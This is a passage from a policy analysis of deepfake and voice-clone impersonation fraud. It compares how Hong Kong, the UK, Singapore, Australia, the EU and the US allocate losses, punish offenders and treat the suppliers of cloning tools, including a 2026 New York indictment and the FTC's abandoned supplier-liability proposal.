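The Hong Kong government has so far relied on laws that do not mention AI. Fraud carries up to 14 years in prison, whatever tools the criminal uses. In June 2024 the government said most laws against crime in the real world also apply online. In December it confirmed that no law restricted the use of AI by social media platforms or their users to create what they publish.

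Tan Yueheng, the legislator whose question prompted the June reply, wanted a specific law but admitted it would be hard to write. In an interview in *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024), Tan asked whether such a law should regulate the developers of deepfake technology or the people who use it to create false images, a question the government has not answered.

By July 2026 the Hong Kong government's position had softened slightly. Its *LCQ11* describes a working group that will review existing laws for gaps and consider whether AI needs new ones. The city's Law Reform Commission is separately studying crimes that computers make easier, which may include offences involving deepfakes. The only instrument for makers and users of generative AI is an April 2025 guideline, which recommends labels and watermarks but does not require them.

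The police count so few deepfake cases that it is hard to tell how urgent a new law is. They recorded no deepfake scams between January and May 2026, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). But the identity verification company Sumsub reported that deepfake cases in Hong Kong had risen tenfold in the year to early 2024. Sumsub sells protection against such fraud, and a failed attempt to fool an identity check would not usually become a police case. The police figure, like the FBI's, leaves out victims who never suspected a fake.

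A count of zero is also a poor guide to the size of the next theft. The largest fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025 cost the victim HK$145 million. The criminals used a deepfake to pose as someone the victim knew and redirected transfers of virtual assets, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. A bank's payment checks would not cover a transfer between cryptocurrency wallets.

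### The argument over who should pay

When a thief breaks into a bank account, the bank usually bears the loss. Hong Kong's banking code, for example, protects the customer unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. In authorised payment fraud, the customer tells the bank to make the payment, and traditionally the customer bears the loss.

The case for changing this is that a bank has little financial reason to prevent scams if the victim bears every loss. It can hold a payment, question a customer or refuse to open an account for a suspected stooge, but each of these costs money and annoys honest customers. In the HKMA's *Who Bears the Responsibility for Scam Losses?* (2025), its deputy chief executive, Arthur Yuen, accepts this argument but says that making banks pay for everything would also do harm, because customers might become less careful and some would pretend to be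 victims to claim a refund.

Yuen illustrates the middle course with two extreme cases. If the bank's system identifies a probable scam but the bank fails to warn the customer, the bank should bear some of the loss. If the customer pays despite repeated warnings from the bank, the customer bears the loss. Most frauds fall between these extremes. In September 2025 the HKMA proposed a framework for dividing those losses that would take into account the bank's controls, the customer's conduct and circumstances such as old age. It covers only individual customers, according to The Standard's *HKMA issues guidelines on authorized payment fraud claims*, so Arup could not have used it.

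Banks reply that they cannot see the deception, because the fake voice or face appears on someone else's channel. The bank sees an amount, a recipient and a genuine instruction from the right person. SCMP reported that Yuen told a bankers' conference it would be "unrealistic and really unfair" to expect banks to prevent every scam.

The reply is correct about the call but less convincing about the money. A bank can notice that a pensioner is emptying a savings account into one opened last week without knowing that a voice is cloned. The receiving bank may see even more, such as a new account that takes in millions and immediately sends them out. This is a good reason to make the receiving bank cover part of the loss, as the UK does. Bank duties are also unusually robust to better cloning, because the pattern of payments stays the same however good the fake is.

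### Five approaches outside Hong Kong

Governments differ on who pays for fraud losses. The table shows how each set of rules would apply to a company of Arup's size and to a grandparent who makes a bank transfer to someone posing as a relative.

| Rules | Status | A company like Arup | A tricked grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FinCEN alert | Guidance, issued November 2024 | No refund | No refund |
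| UK mandatory reimbursement | In force since October 2024 | Not covered | Refund of up to £85,000 |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | In force since December 2024 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Passed February 2025; duties arrive sector by sector | Not covered | Possible compensation if a regulated firm broke its duties |
| EU payment rules | Agreed November 2025; not yet applicable | No automatic refund | Refund only if the bank's fraud prevention fell short |

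**United States.** The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, published an alert about deepfakes on 13 November 2024. It mainly covers criminals who use AI-made identity documents, photographs and videos to open accounts. It lists warning signs, such as a customer whose photo does not match their other details or who claims repeated technical trouble during a live video check. FinCEN also asks banks to include a set phrase in their reports so that investigators can find deepfake cases.

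The alert also mentions fraudsters who pose as executives or as relatives in distress. It creates no new duty, since banks already had to report suspicious transactions. Reporting a transaction also does not return the victim's money. Federal law generally makes US banks refund electronic payments that a customer did not authorise, but not those that a fraudster persuaded the customer to make. Sharon Brightwell, who gave her cash to a courier, would have had no claim under that law.

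British rules favour victims the most. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer within the UK. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 per claim but cut it to £85,000 shortly before the rules took effect.

The sending firm may deduct up to £100, though not from a vulnerable customer whose vulnerability contributed to the loss. It can refuse a claim if the customer was complicit or grossly negligent, which means much more than careless. The scheme excludes cash, cards, cryptocurrency and payments abroad. It protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees, while Arup has more than 18,000. Even if Arup had qualified, £85,000 would have been less than half a per cent of its loss.

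A British grandparent who transferred £10,000 to the bank account of someone posing as their grandson would normally get almost all of it back, without having to show that the voice was cloned. The scheme would not cover cash handed to a courier.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers a narrower fraud, in which a criminal sends a link to a fake website, the victim enters banking details there, and the criminal uses them to take money without the victim's knowledge. If the bank failed in a listed duty, such as sending a transaction alert or delaying risky activity after someone sets up a new security token, it bears the full loss. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company failed to block a scam text message, the telephone company pays. If both did what the rules require, the victim bears the loss.

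The framework excludes payments that the customer authorises, so it covers neither Arup nor the grandparent. Since July 2025, however, police in Singapore who reasonably believe that someone is about to send money to a scammer have been able to order banks to restrict that person's account. This power addresses one of Yuen's extreme cases, the customer who ignores every warning, by stopping the payment instead of deciding who should bear the loss. It depends on somebody, often a relative or the bank, alerting the police in time.

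Australia's Scams Prevention Framework imposes general duties to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, with penalties that can exceed A$50 million. The duties bind an industry only after the government designates it, and ministers chose banks, telephone companies and certain digital platforms first. In late 2025 the Treasury planned to start in mid-2026 and add detailed codes later. A victim can seek compensation from a firm that broke its duties, but does not get the near-automatic refund that the UK offers. The framework protects individuals and small businesses.

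In June 2026, before the new framework took effect, an Australian court ordered HSBC's Australian bank to pay A$35 million after the bank admitted widespread failures to protect customers from scams (Martin, 2026, *HSBC hit with $35m penalty over scam protection failures*). The regulator called the penalty a world first (Prickett, 2026, *Australian regulator calls $24.6 million HSBC Australia fine a world first*). The penalty was based on older financial services law, which suggests that a regulator with enough evidence of poor systems can punish a bank without a special law on scams.

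Under European Union rules that negotiators agreed in November 2025, banks will have to refund consumers deceived by someone posing as the bank. A customer fooled by a cloned voice claiming to be from the bank's fraud department would qualify, but a grandparent fooled by a clone of a grandson's voice would not. Banks will also be liable for losses if they fail to put proper fraud prevention in place, which could help the grandparent. The rules have a long transition period and do not apply yet.

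Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had a preventive duty to check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. This catches a criminal who claims that an account belongs to a known supplier, but it would not catch one who tells an employee that secrecy requires paying a named stranger.

### What the duties have done to losses

The UK's rules have clearly returned money to victims. In their first nine months, firms refunded about 88% of the money lost in cases that the scheme covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. The rules' effect on fraud is much less clear. The trade body UK Finance recorded 8% fewer cases of authorised payment fraud in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but total losses rose 12%, to £257.5 million. Banks may be stopping more of the small frauds while criminals concentrate on larger ones, but a few months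 of totals cannot separate the effect of the rules from other changes. The fall in cases is some evidence against the fear that refunds would make customers careless, since that should have led to more cases.

A fall in losses is weak evidence that any one law worked. In Australia, reported losses fell by about a quarter in 2024, before anyone had to comply with the framework. Banks, telephone companies and the government's anti-scam centre had already begun to cooperate, and the prospect of a law may have encouraged them.

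Losses also fell in Hong Kong, which has no reimbursement scheme. They dropped 11.3% in 2025, to about HK$8.1 billion, according to the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*, and the number of cases declined for the first time since 2019. In the first half of 2026, cases and losses each fell by only 1%, according to TVB News' *HK logs 20,000 scam cases in Jan-Jun, totalling $3.5bn* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for about half of the losses.

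None of these figures covers only fraud with cloned voices or faces. None of the schemes requires the supplier of the cloning tool to cover part of the loss. A British bank that refunds a victim can recover half from the receiving bank, but the refund gives a cloning service no financial reason to check whose voice a customer is copying.

### Platforms that carry scam advertisements

Banks complain that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. In a celebrity investment scam, a social media company may have earned money from showing the victim the advertisement. When the UK made banks refund victims in October 2024, the duties on fraudulent advertising in its Online Safety Act had not yet taken effect.

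Hong Kong still relies largely on asking platforms to remove fraudulent content. One deepfake showed the city's leader, John Lee, telling viewers that HK$2,000 would become about HK$60,000 within a week. It was among 21 fake videos of officials and celebrities that the police found or heard about between November 2023 and May 2024, and platforms removed all of them when asked. Platforms also took down more than 67,000 items of fraudulent content at the police's request in the first eight months of 2025. In June 2026 the government said that existing laws, including a ban on false descriptions of goods and services, already cover deceptive advertisements (Digital Watch's *Hong Kong details rules on online advertisements*). Removal on request works only after someone has noticed the advertisement, and by then viewers may already have paid.

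In September 2025, Singapore's police used the Online Criminal Harms Act to order Meta, which owns Facebook, to act against advertisements and accounts that impersonated government office holders. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million if it failed to comply without a reasonable excuse. Australia's framework will impose a broader duty by requiring designated platforms to take reasonable steps against scams before anyone complains, though its effect will depend on what the codes and courts consider reasonable.

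The EU's new rules go further. A bank that has refunded a victim of fraudulent content will be able to recover the money from a platform that knew about the content and left it up. The largest platforms and search engines will also have to check that companies advertising financial services are authorised to offer them. That check could stop an unlicensed investment club from buying an advertisement featuring a cloned celebrity, even if nobody detects the clone. The liability to banks is narrower, because a platform that promptly removes an advertisement once it learns of the fraud will owe them nothing, however many people have already responded.

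## Criminal penalties for AI impersonation

The main fraud statutes in the United States apply no matter how the thief deceives the victim, so stealing money with a cloned voice was a serious crime even before voice cloning became cheap. Some members of Congress still want new offences and heavier penalties. In 2026, the federal government began a large campaign against scams of all kinds.

### What was already a crime

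Wire fraud is the charge that fits best. Prosecutors must show that the defendant joined a scheme to get money or property by lying about something that mattered, meant to defraud the victim, and used an interstate or international communication such as a phone call, an email or a bank transfer. A caller who uses a cloned voice to pose as a woman's daughter is lying about who is speaking, which counts as such a lie. The scheme does not have to succeed, so the caller is guilty even if the woman hangs up. The usual maximum sentence is 20 years.

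A person commits aggravated identity theft by using someone else's identity without permission while committing certain other felonies, including wire fraud. The offence adds a fixed two years to the sentence for the fraud. The federal list of identifying details includes a "voice print", a phrase that dates from the 1990s. A court might not treat a clone as a voice print, but that hardly matters if the caller also uses the real person's name. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited the offence to cases where the misuse of identity is central to the crime. Posing as a chief executive to obtain a payment easily meets that test.

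Money laundering law applies to people who move the proceeds to hide the money's source, including gang members who never spoke to a victim or used the software.

Prosecutors can also charge anyone who knowingly and deliberately helps with a fraud. In principle that includes a voice-cloning service, but prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew what its customer was doing and meant to help. Taking a customer's money without asking questions is not enough, unless the company deliberately avoided learning the truth.

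### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment that applies these laws to deepfakes. They allege that Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan, Guy Sheetrit and others took about $129 million from companies around the world between 2024 and 2026 by imitating executives and lawyers. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested Soall in Spain on 17 June, Hazan in Spain on 5 August and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom on 7 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The extradition requests are pending. No jury has heard the case, and all three men are presumed innocent.

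The alleged method resembles the theft from Arup but adds a fake lawyer. An employee, often in accounting, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call that followed, the fraudsters used AI to copy the executive's voice and sometimes face, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The fake executive then referred the employee to the fake lawyer, supposedly from a major firm, who gave the payment instructions.

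Soall is said to have played mostly British lawyers, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Part of the script aimed to stop employees from discussing the matter with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a blog summary of the official announcement. The lawyer made the secrecy look normal and gave doubtful employees someone who would confirm the story.

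In one attempted fraud in October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment (Edelson, 2026, *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*).

Prosecutors list only six losses, ranging from about $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. The other four victims were hospital systems in Missouri and California, a Massachusetts mutual fund company and a Florida pet food company. The losses total about $31.9 million, slightly more than the $30 million that the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in 2025, although the indictment covers a longer period and includes a victim outside the United States. The money allegedly went to accounts in nine countries, including Spain, China and the United Arab Emirates, before the gang converted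 it to cryptocurrency. Hazan, whom prosecutors describe as a launderer, allegedly boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years.

Each man faces seven counts: two for wire fraud, three for money laundering and two for aggravated identity theft. One of the fraud counts and one of the laundering counts are for conspiracy. The fraud and laundering counts carry up to 20 years each and the identity theft counts carry two years each, which adds up to the 104 years Greig (2026) reports in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*. Judges rarely impose close to such a total because they can let sentences run at the same time.

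None of the seven counts requires prosecutors to prove that a voice was synthetic, so all seven could stand even if the voices on the calls were a human mimic's. For the same reason, the public can learn very little about the software from the case. The official announcement does not name the tools, and the indictment charges no supplier.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before the US Congress deal directly with AI fraud: the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), the *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (2025) and the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*. All three have sponsors from both parties, but none had moved beyond introduction by 3 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. An earlier version of the Deterrence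 Act, from November 2024, is already defunct, as AGORA's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* entry shows. (AGORA is a database of AI laws and proposals.)

| Bill | Main change | Maximum prison term | Effect on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Higher fines for existing crimes committed with AI | Same as now: 20 years for wire fraud | No duty |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | New offence of digital impersonation with intent to defraud | 3 years | No duty |
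| AI Scam Prevention Act | Civil ban on impersonation scams, enforced by the FTC | None | Liability for substantial assistance to a fraudster, if the supplier knew or should have known |

The Deterrence Act would not raise maximum prison terms for the AI-assisted crimes it covers, although *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), a page from the office of its lead sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, describes it as doing so. Mail fraud, wire fraud and money laundering already carry up to 20 years, bank fraud up to 30, and impersonating a federal official up to three. The bill's text sets the same maximums when these crimes are committed with the assistance of AI.

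The bill would raise maximum fines, but mainly for small thefts. Under present law, a court can usually fine an individual up to $250,000 for wire fraud, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. A person convicted of stealing $129 million could already be fined up to $258 million, so the bill's $1 million fine would add nothing. For a theft of $15,000, like the one from Sharon Brightwell, the maximum would rise from $250,000 to $1 million, though few people who steal $15,000 at a time could pay either sum.

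The bill is also meant to address the impersonation of senior officials, and its findings cite two cases from 2025. In May, someone posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls and messages to senators, governors and business leaders. That summer, someone posing as Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The bill treats the use of AI as established in both cases, but Lieu's office reports only that some recipients in the Wiles case thought the voice sounded AI-generated. Wiles reportedly said that her phone had been hacked.

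Whoever impersonated Rubio was apparently trying to obtain information and access to accounts. Impersonating a federal official to obtain documents or anything else of value is already a crime. The bill would add a fine of up to $1 million, but the people behind both impersonations were still unidentified when its sponsors introduced it in November 2025.

Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud* reports that civil liberties groups ask how prosecutors would prove that AI was involved, and whether the definition of AI is narrow enough. The phrase "with the assistance of artificial intelligence" could cover both a fraudster who clones a voice and one who merely asks a chatbot to correct an email. Proving AI involvement would be difficult in a case like Jennifer DeStefano's, where it is unclear whether the voice was a clone. Without that proof, prosecutors could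 still charge ordinary wire fraud, but they could not seek the higher fine.

The Accountability Act would make it a separate crime to pose as a real or imaginary person in a "digital impersonation" with intent to defraud someone of money or anything else of value. A reasonable person must be unable to tell the fake from an authentic recording. Threatening to commit the offence to extort or intimidate would carry the same penalty. A convicted offender would also forfeit the proceeds and any personal property used in the crime.

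In a statement published by Rep. Vern Buchanan's office, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, supports the bill because existing fraud laws "were not designed for a world" of easy cloning. They were not, but this does not show that they fail to cover any fraud. A prosecutor who could prove the new offence could almost always prove wire fraud, which carries a maximum sentence nearly seven times as long. The new offence would also be harder to prove because it requires a clone to be indistinguishable from the real voice, and a crude clone can fool a terrified parent. A prosecutor might still find it useful as a lesser charge in a plea bargain.

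The bill's other parts are more likely to have an effect. It would let the FTC seek civil penalties from impersonators, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. It would also state that US courts have jurisdiction over the offence when it is committed abroad. Wire fraud law already reaches many foreign callers, because a call to an American victim uses American networks, but an explicit rule would make jurisdiction harder to dispute. Within 90 days the FTC would have to list the ten countries where most such fraud against Americans originates, and it could then seek cooperation agreements with them.

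The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology convene a working group on recognising, preventing and tracing digital impersonations. It reserves places for banks, health care, retailers, telephone companies, online platforms and scientists who understand deepfake generation or detection, but not for cloning services. The group would publish voluntary best practices within a year. Microsoft supports the bill, which would not require the company to change its AI models.

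**The Scam Prevention Act** is not a criminal law, but is the only one of the three that could make a supplier liable. It would make it unlawful to copy anyone's image or voice with intent to defraud, or to give "substantial assistance" to someone doing so. A person who helps would be liable if they knew or reasonably should have known about the fraud. The FTC would enforce both rules.

"Should have known" is much easier to prove than the knowledge and intent that criminal law requires of an accomplice. A cloning service that received repeated complaints about one customer and kept serving them could be liable. However, the bill would not require the service to check every voice in advance, and a service with no warning signs might not be liable. The clause would be even weaker against the developer of an open-weight model, who usually does not know who is using it.

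The bill would also add AI voices to the TCPA. Its definition covers machine-generated speech that seems to come from someone who did not say it. The FCC's 2024 ruling left unclear whether the TCPA covers fraudsters who convert their own voices in real time, and the bill's definition would remove most of that doubt.

### State laws, and why most deepfake statutes concern something else

Some states have enacted criminal penalties of the kind Congress is still considering. Pennsylvania made "digital forgery" a crime in July 2025. It is normally a misdemeanour but becomes a felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison, when the offender intends to defraud, coerce or steal. In April 2025, New Jersey made it a crime to create deceptive audio or video in order to commit another offence, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $30,000. Both laws probably cover cloning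 a grandson's voice to get money from his grandmother.

New Hampshire's statute, in force since January 2025, is a worse fit for impersonation fraud. It makes it a felony to use a deepfake of an identifiable person to embarrass, extort or otherwise harm that person, but the person who loses money in these frauds is usually someone else. For example, when a caller uses a cloned voice to trick a grandmother into sending money, the grandson whose voice was copied may not know about it.

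These laws punish people who make or spread deepfakes for a harmful purpose, but they do not require a cloning service to find out what its customers intend.

A high-school student campaigned for New Jersey's law after boys at her school circulated AI-made nude pictures of female classmates. Concern about such images, rather than fraud, also led to the main federal statute on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. It could apply to a criminal who threatens to publish a fake nude unless the victim pays, but it would not apply to one who uses a cloned voice to ask for bail money.

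Legislators concentrated on sexual images and elections largely because existing law had more gaps there. Before 2025, publishing a fake nude picture of an adult was not in itself a federal crime. Lying about a political opponent is mostly legal, and the First Amendment makes it difficult to prohibit. Fraud, by contrast, was already a crime, and the First Amendment does not protect lies told to steal money.

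Fraud bills have advanced less in Congress than measures on sexual deepfakes. Steptoe's selection of federal measures includes five on fraud (the three bills above, the QUIET Act on robocalls and a bill on scam advertisements), five on sexual images and four on AI in elections. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is law, and a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue passed the Senate in January 2026, but all five fraud bills were still pending in August.

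### The enforcement campaign of 2026

Without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed Executive Order 14390 on 6 March 2026, directing a government-wide crackdown on scams and online fraud. By late November prosecutors had acted in more than 400 cases against more than 800 defendants, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers, Targeting Over 800 Defendants* (2026). These actions included new charges, extraditions, convictions and sentences. US officials also helped with raids on scam call centres and compounds in more than ten countries, and the FBI said it had seized nearly $17 billion.

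The headline figures do not separate AI cases from others, so they do not show how much of the campaign concerned cloned voices or faces. The $129 million indictment is clearly an AI case, but most of the campaign's targets are scam networks that may use AI for only some tasks.

In early November the Justice Department also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is its main link to a similar group at the White House (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its stated purpose is to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating AI (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

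That wording emphasises misuse, but the task force has since turned to companies as well. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors usually consider such programmes when deciding whether to charge a company or how severely to punish it. A cloning service may therefore want evidence that it tried to prevent fraud. But the guidance does not create a new offence, and a company has little to fear from it unless there are grounds to investigate the company for a crime.

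On 19 November the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security announced the Threat Disruption Center, which sorts victims' complaints, maps criminal networks and shares intelligence with companies. A company that receives a warning can pause a payment, take down a website or ban an account under its own terms of service, while the police investigate separately. *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026) reports that the centre had already acted against more than 1,600 scam websites and identified 101 new fraud networks, according to TRM Labs, which supplies the centre's technology.

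The centre's work focuses on social media, web hosting, internet domains, cryptocurrency and banking. Cloning services could also join, since they too can close a fraudster's account, but participation is voluntary.

### Whether punishment deters

Supporters of heavier penalties assume that criminals weigh the money they might make against the punishment they might receive. On that assumption, deterrence depends on the length of the sentence multiplied by the chance of serving it. If a fraudster faces a ten-year sentence but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being convicted, the expected punishment is less than four days in prison, and doubling the sentence adds less than four more.

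A fraudster's odds of being prosecuted are unknown but plausibly low. The 2026 campaign reached about 800 defendants in under nine months, while the FBI receives about a million complaints of all kinds a year, or very roughly one defendant per thousand complaints, and most victims never complain. An individual fraudster's risk is higher than that ratio because one gang can be responsible for thousands of complaints, and the risk grows the longer the gang operates. The three men in the New York case allegedly targeted thousands of companies before their arrests.

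Biometric Update notes the argument that harsher penalties do little to stop networks outside US jurisdiction. An armed group protects some scam compounds in Myanmar, and the US Treasury sanctioned two of its leaders in November 2026. Longer American sentences can hardly deter the trafficked workers in such compounds, because they did not choose the work. Even a previous conviction may not deter an offender. In 2008, a New York court convicted Hazan of conspiracy to commit bank fraud, which did not deter him if the new allegations are true.

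Some offenders abroad do end up in American courts. In August 2025, three Ghanaian men arrived in New York to face charges over more than $100 million in romance scams and business email compromise, while a fourth remained at large, according to Particle News' *DOJ indicts four Ghanaian nationals*. The case did not involve AI, but extradition works the same way whatever tools the suspects used. If Spain and the United Kingdom hand over the three men in the $129 million case, people who run deepfake frauds from Europe will have good reason to fear extradition.

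Traditional fraud charges help with extradition because treaties generally require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and every country punishes fraud. A defendant might have more grounds to dispute extradition for a new offense of "digital impersonation." The larger obstacle is that the United States has no extradition treaty with some of the countries most important to these cases, including China and Cambodia.

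Seizing money can work even when prosecutors cannot arrest the suspect, and it removes the motive for the crime. The $17 billion is close to the $20.9 billion in losses that the FBI recorded for 2025, but the government is not necessarily recovering most of what victims lose. The $17 billion may include a single case from October 2025, before the executive order, in which prosecutors moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin linked to the chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian company accused of running scam compounds. Victims must also prove their claims before they receive any of the money.

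Coordinated arrests also disrupt scam networks for a while. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crypto scam networks targeting Americans dismantled in global sting, 270+ arrested* describes one such operation and the FBI's Operation Level Up, in which agents contact people who appear to be in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam. These warnings can work even if the police never find the offender. By April 2026, the programme had alerted nearly 9,000 people and prevented an estimated $562 million in losses.

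## The US attempt to make tool suppliers liable for impersonation fraud

In February 2024 the FTC proposed making suppliers liable if they had reason to know that someone would use their product for impersonation. This would be much easier to prove than the criminal test for accomplices. The agency dropped the proposal ten months later. In December 2025 it also cancelled a similarly reasoned order against an AI writing tool.

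### The rule on fake officials and companies

On 15 February 2024 the FTC finalised a rule against impersonating governments and businesses, and it took effect on 1 April. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) makes it unlawful to pose as a government, a business or an officer of either, or to falsely claim affiliation with one, if the lie is material and affects commerce. "Officer" includes executives, officials, employees and agents. The rule does not cover parody, costumes or political speech.

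Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, already made it illegal to pose as the tax office to take someone's money. But the FTC lacked a quick way to get the money back, because in 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section of the Act the agency had used to recover victims' losses did not allow it to do so. When someone breaks a specific rule, the FTC can seek refunds another way. It can also seek civil penalties if the offender knew, or clearly should have known, that the rule prohibited the conduct.

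This rule covers only impersonation of governments and businesses. It applies to a caller who clones a sheriff's voice to threaten arrest or poses as a company's chief financial officer, but not to one who imitates someone's crying daughter.

On the same day, the FTC proposed to close that gap with a supplement to the rule that would have prohibited impersonating individuals, real or fictitious. This would have covered both the fake daughter and the invented suitor. *Who's Liable for Deepfakes?*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, includes false dating profiles among the examples.

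The supplement also contained a clause on suppliers. An earlier version, from 2022, would have prohibited providing the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation, whatever the supplier knew. The FTC's standard example was a person who makes fake tax-agent badges to sell, according to *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation-Fraud Rulemaking*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Trade associations feared that this wording would make firms liable even if they did not know what their customers were doing, and the FTC left it out of the final rule. The new clause applied only to suppliers with "knowledge or reason to know" that someone would use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation. In its announcement, the FTC suggested that these could include "an AI platform that creates images, video, or text".

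Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote in the *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024) that, for example, a developer would be liable if it made a tool for generating deepfakes of tax officials and should have known that scammers would use it to deceive taxpayers. That case is easy because such a tool has few honest uses, but cloning services are harder to judge because many of their customers are honest.

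### How supplying a tool can break the law

The clause drew on the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, which makes a firm liable for supplying others with the tools to deceive. In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge and Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) cite a 1952 case about a manufacturer that labelled its pen points "Iridium tipped" when they were not. The manufacturer lost, despite arguing that it was only following its customers' instructions.

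To use the doctrine, the FTC must show that the defendant supplied something that others use to deceive consumers. The supplier need not have dealt with the victims or intended to deceive anyone. But there must be some reason to hold it responsible for what others did. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the December 2025 decision on the writing tool, lists three situations in which courts and the agency have found one:

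- the supplier provides misleading marketing material, which sellers use to deceive consumers
- the product is inherently deceptive, as a fake badge would be
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the person receiving the product will use it to violate Section 5.

A voice-cloning company does not normally write its customers' scripts, and its product has legitimate uses. A case against such a company would therefore usually depend on what the company knew about how customers used its product.

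The doctrine treats supplying the tool as the firm's own violation. This matters because the FTC Act does not authorise the agency to punish a firm merely for assisting someone else's violation. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, argued that the proposed clause exceeded that authority. Supporters of the 2022 version thought direct liability would be useful because it would let the FTC act against an American supplier even when American courts could not reach the fraudster.

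A firm has "reason to know" something if the facts available to it would lead a sensible business to that conclusion, whether or not anyone there drew it. It is harder to say whether those facts must concern a particular customer. If news reports that criminals use voice clones are enough, every cloning service is liable, but few are if the firm must have reason to suspect a specific customer. The clause proposed in 2024 referred only to goods or services that "will be used" for impersonation, without specifying by whom. The FTC's 2025 list ties the knowledge to the person who receives the product.

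### Three suppliers under the proposed wording

A voice-cloning service would very probably have been liable for a customer's next impersonation if it had received four complaints about the account in a month, each from a family that had a call in a child's voice, and had answered none of them and kept charging the customer. This would have been so even if a court read the clause narrowly. Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted to protect makers of general-purpose tools, but even they accepted liability for a seller that keeps supplying someone it knows to be an impersonator.

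Real complaints would rarely identify the account responsible, because victims hear a voice and do not learn even which software produced it. A service that receives only vague complaints knows that somebody is misusing its product, but not whom to cut off.

A fraudster might use a forged recording of consent to get past a service that requires every customer to show that the voice's owner has agreed. The service should not be liable, because it had no reason to suspect this customer. However, the clause did not explicitly protect firms that took precautions, and screening can produce evidence against them. If the service's software flagged the forged recording and nobody investigated, the FTC could use the flag to show that the service had reason to know.

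Brookman and Gedye (2024), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, supported the clause but noted that it did not specify how far a firm must go once it has reason to know that people use its product for scams. They proposed requiring such a firm to take reasonable measures, meaning those whose benefits to consumers outweigh their drawbacks. This standard would have given the screening service a defence. They also suggested that the FTC publish best practices, such as making it difficult to clone a voice without its owner's consent.

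The publisher of an open-weight model has no user accounts to close, never receives the voice sample, and cannot take the model back from a fraudster who has downloaded it. If the clause required suspicion of a particular user, the publisher would almost never have been liable. The main exception would be a publisher that promoted its model for impersonation. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a distributor was liable for its users' copyright infringement if it had promoted its product for that purpose, and the two digital rights groups thought the same principle should apply here.

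If general awareness were enough, the same publisher could have been liable from the day of release, because someone will almost certainly use a good cloning model for fraud. It could then comply only by withholding the model or building in limits that users could not remove. The proposal's effect on open-weight models therefore depended almost entirely on whether general awareness was enough, which the FTC never resolved.

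### The argument over general-purpose tools

SIIA and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz both supported the supplement's ban on impersonating individuals, but opposed the supplier clause because they objected to making suppliers liable for such impersonation.

Critics of the clause were mainly concerned that most tools have both honest and criminal uses. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka and Jung, 2024), from a technology policy think tank, pointed out that the clause would cover Photoshop as well as generative AI. Voice cloning also helps people with speech impairments, and Apple has built it into the iPhone for them. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for its customers' copyright infringement because the machine had substantial lawful uses. Since that was a copyright case, it offers the FTC guidance but does not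 settle what Section 5 means.

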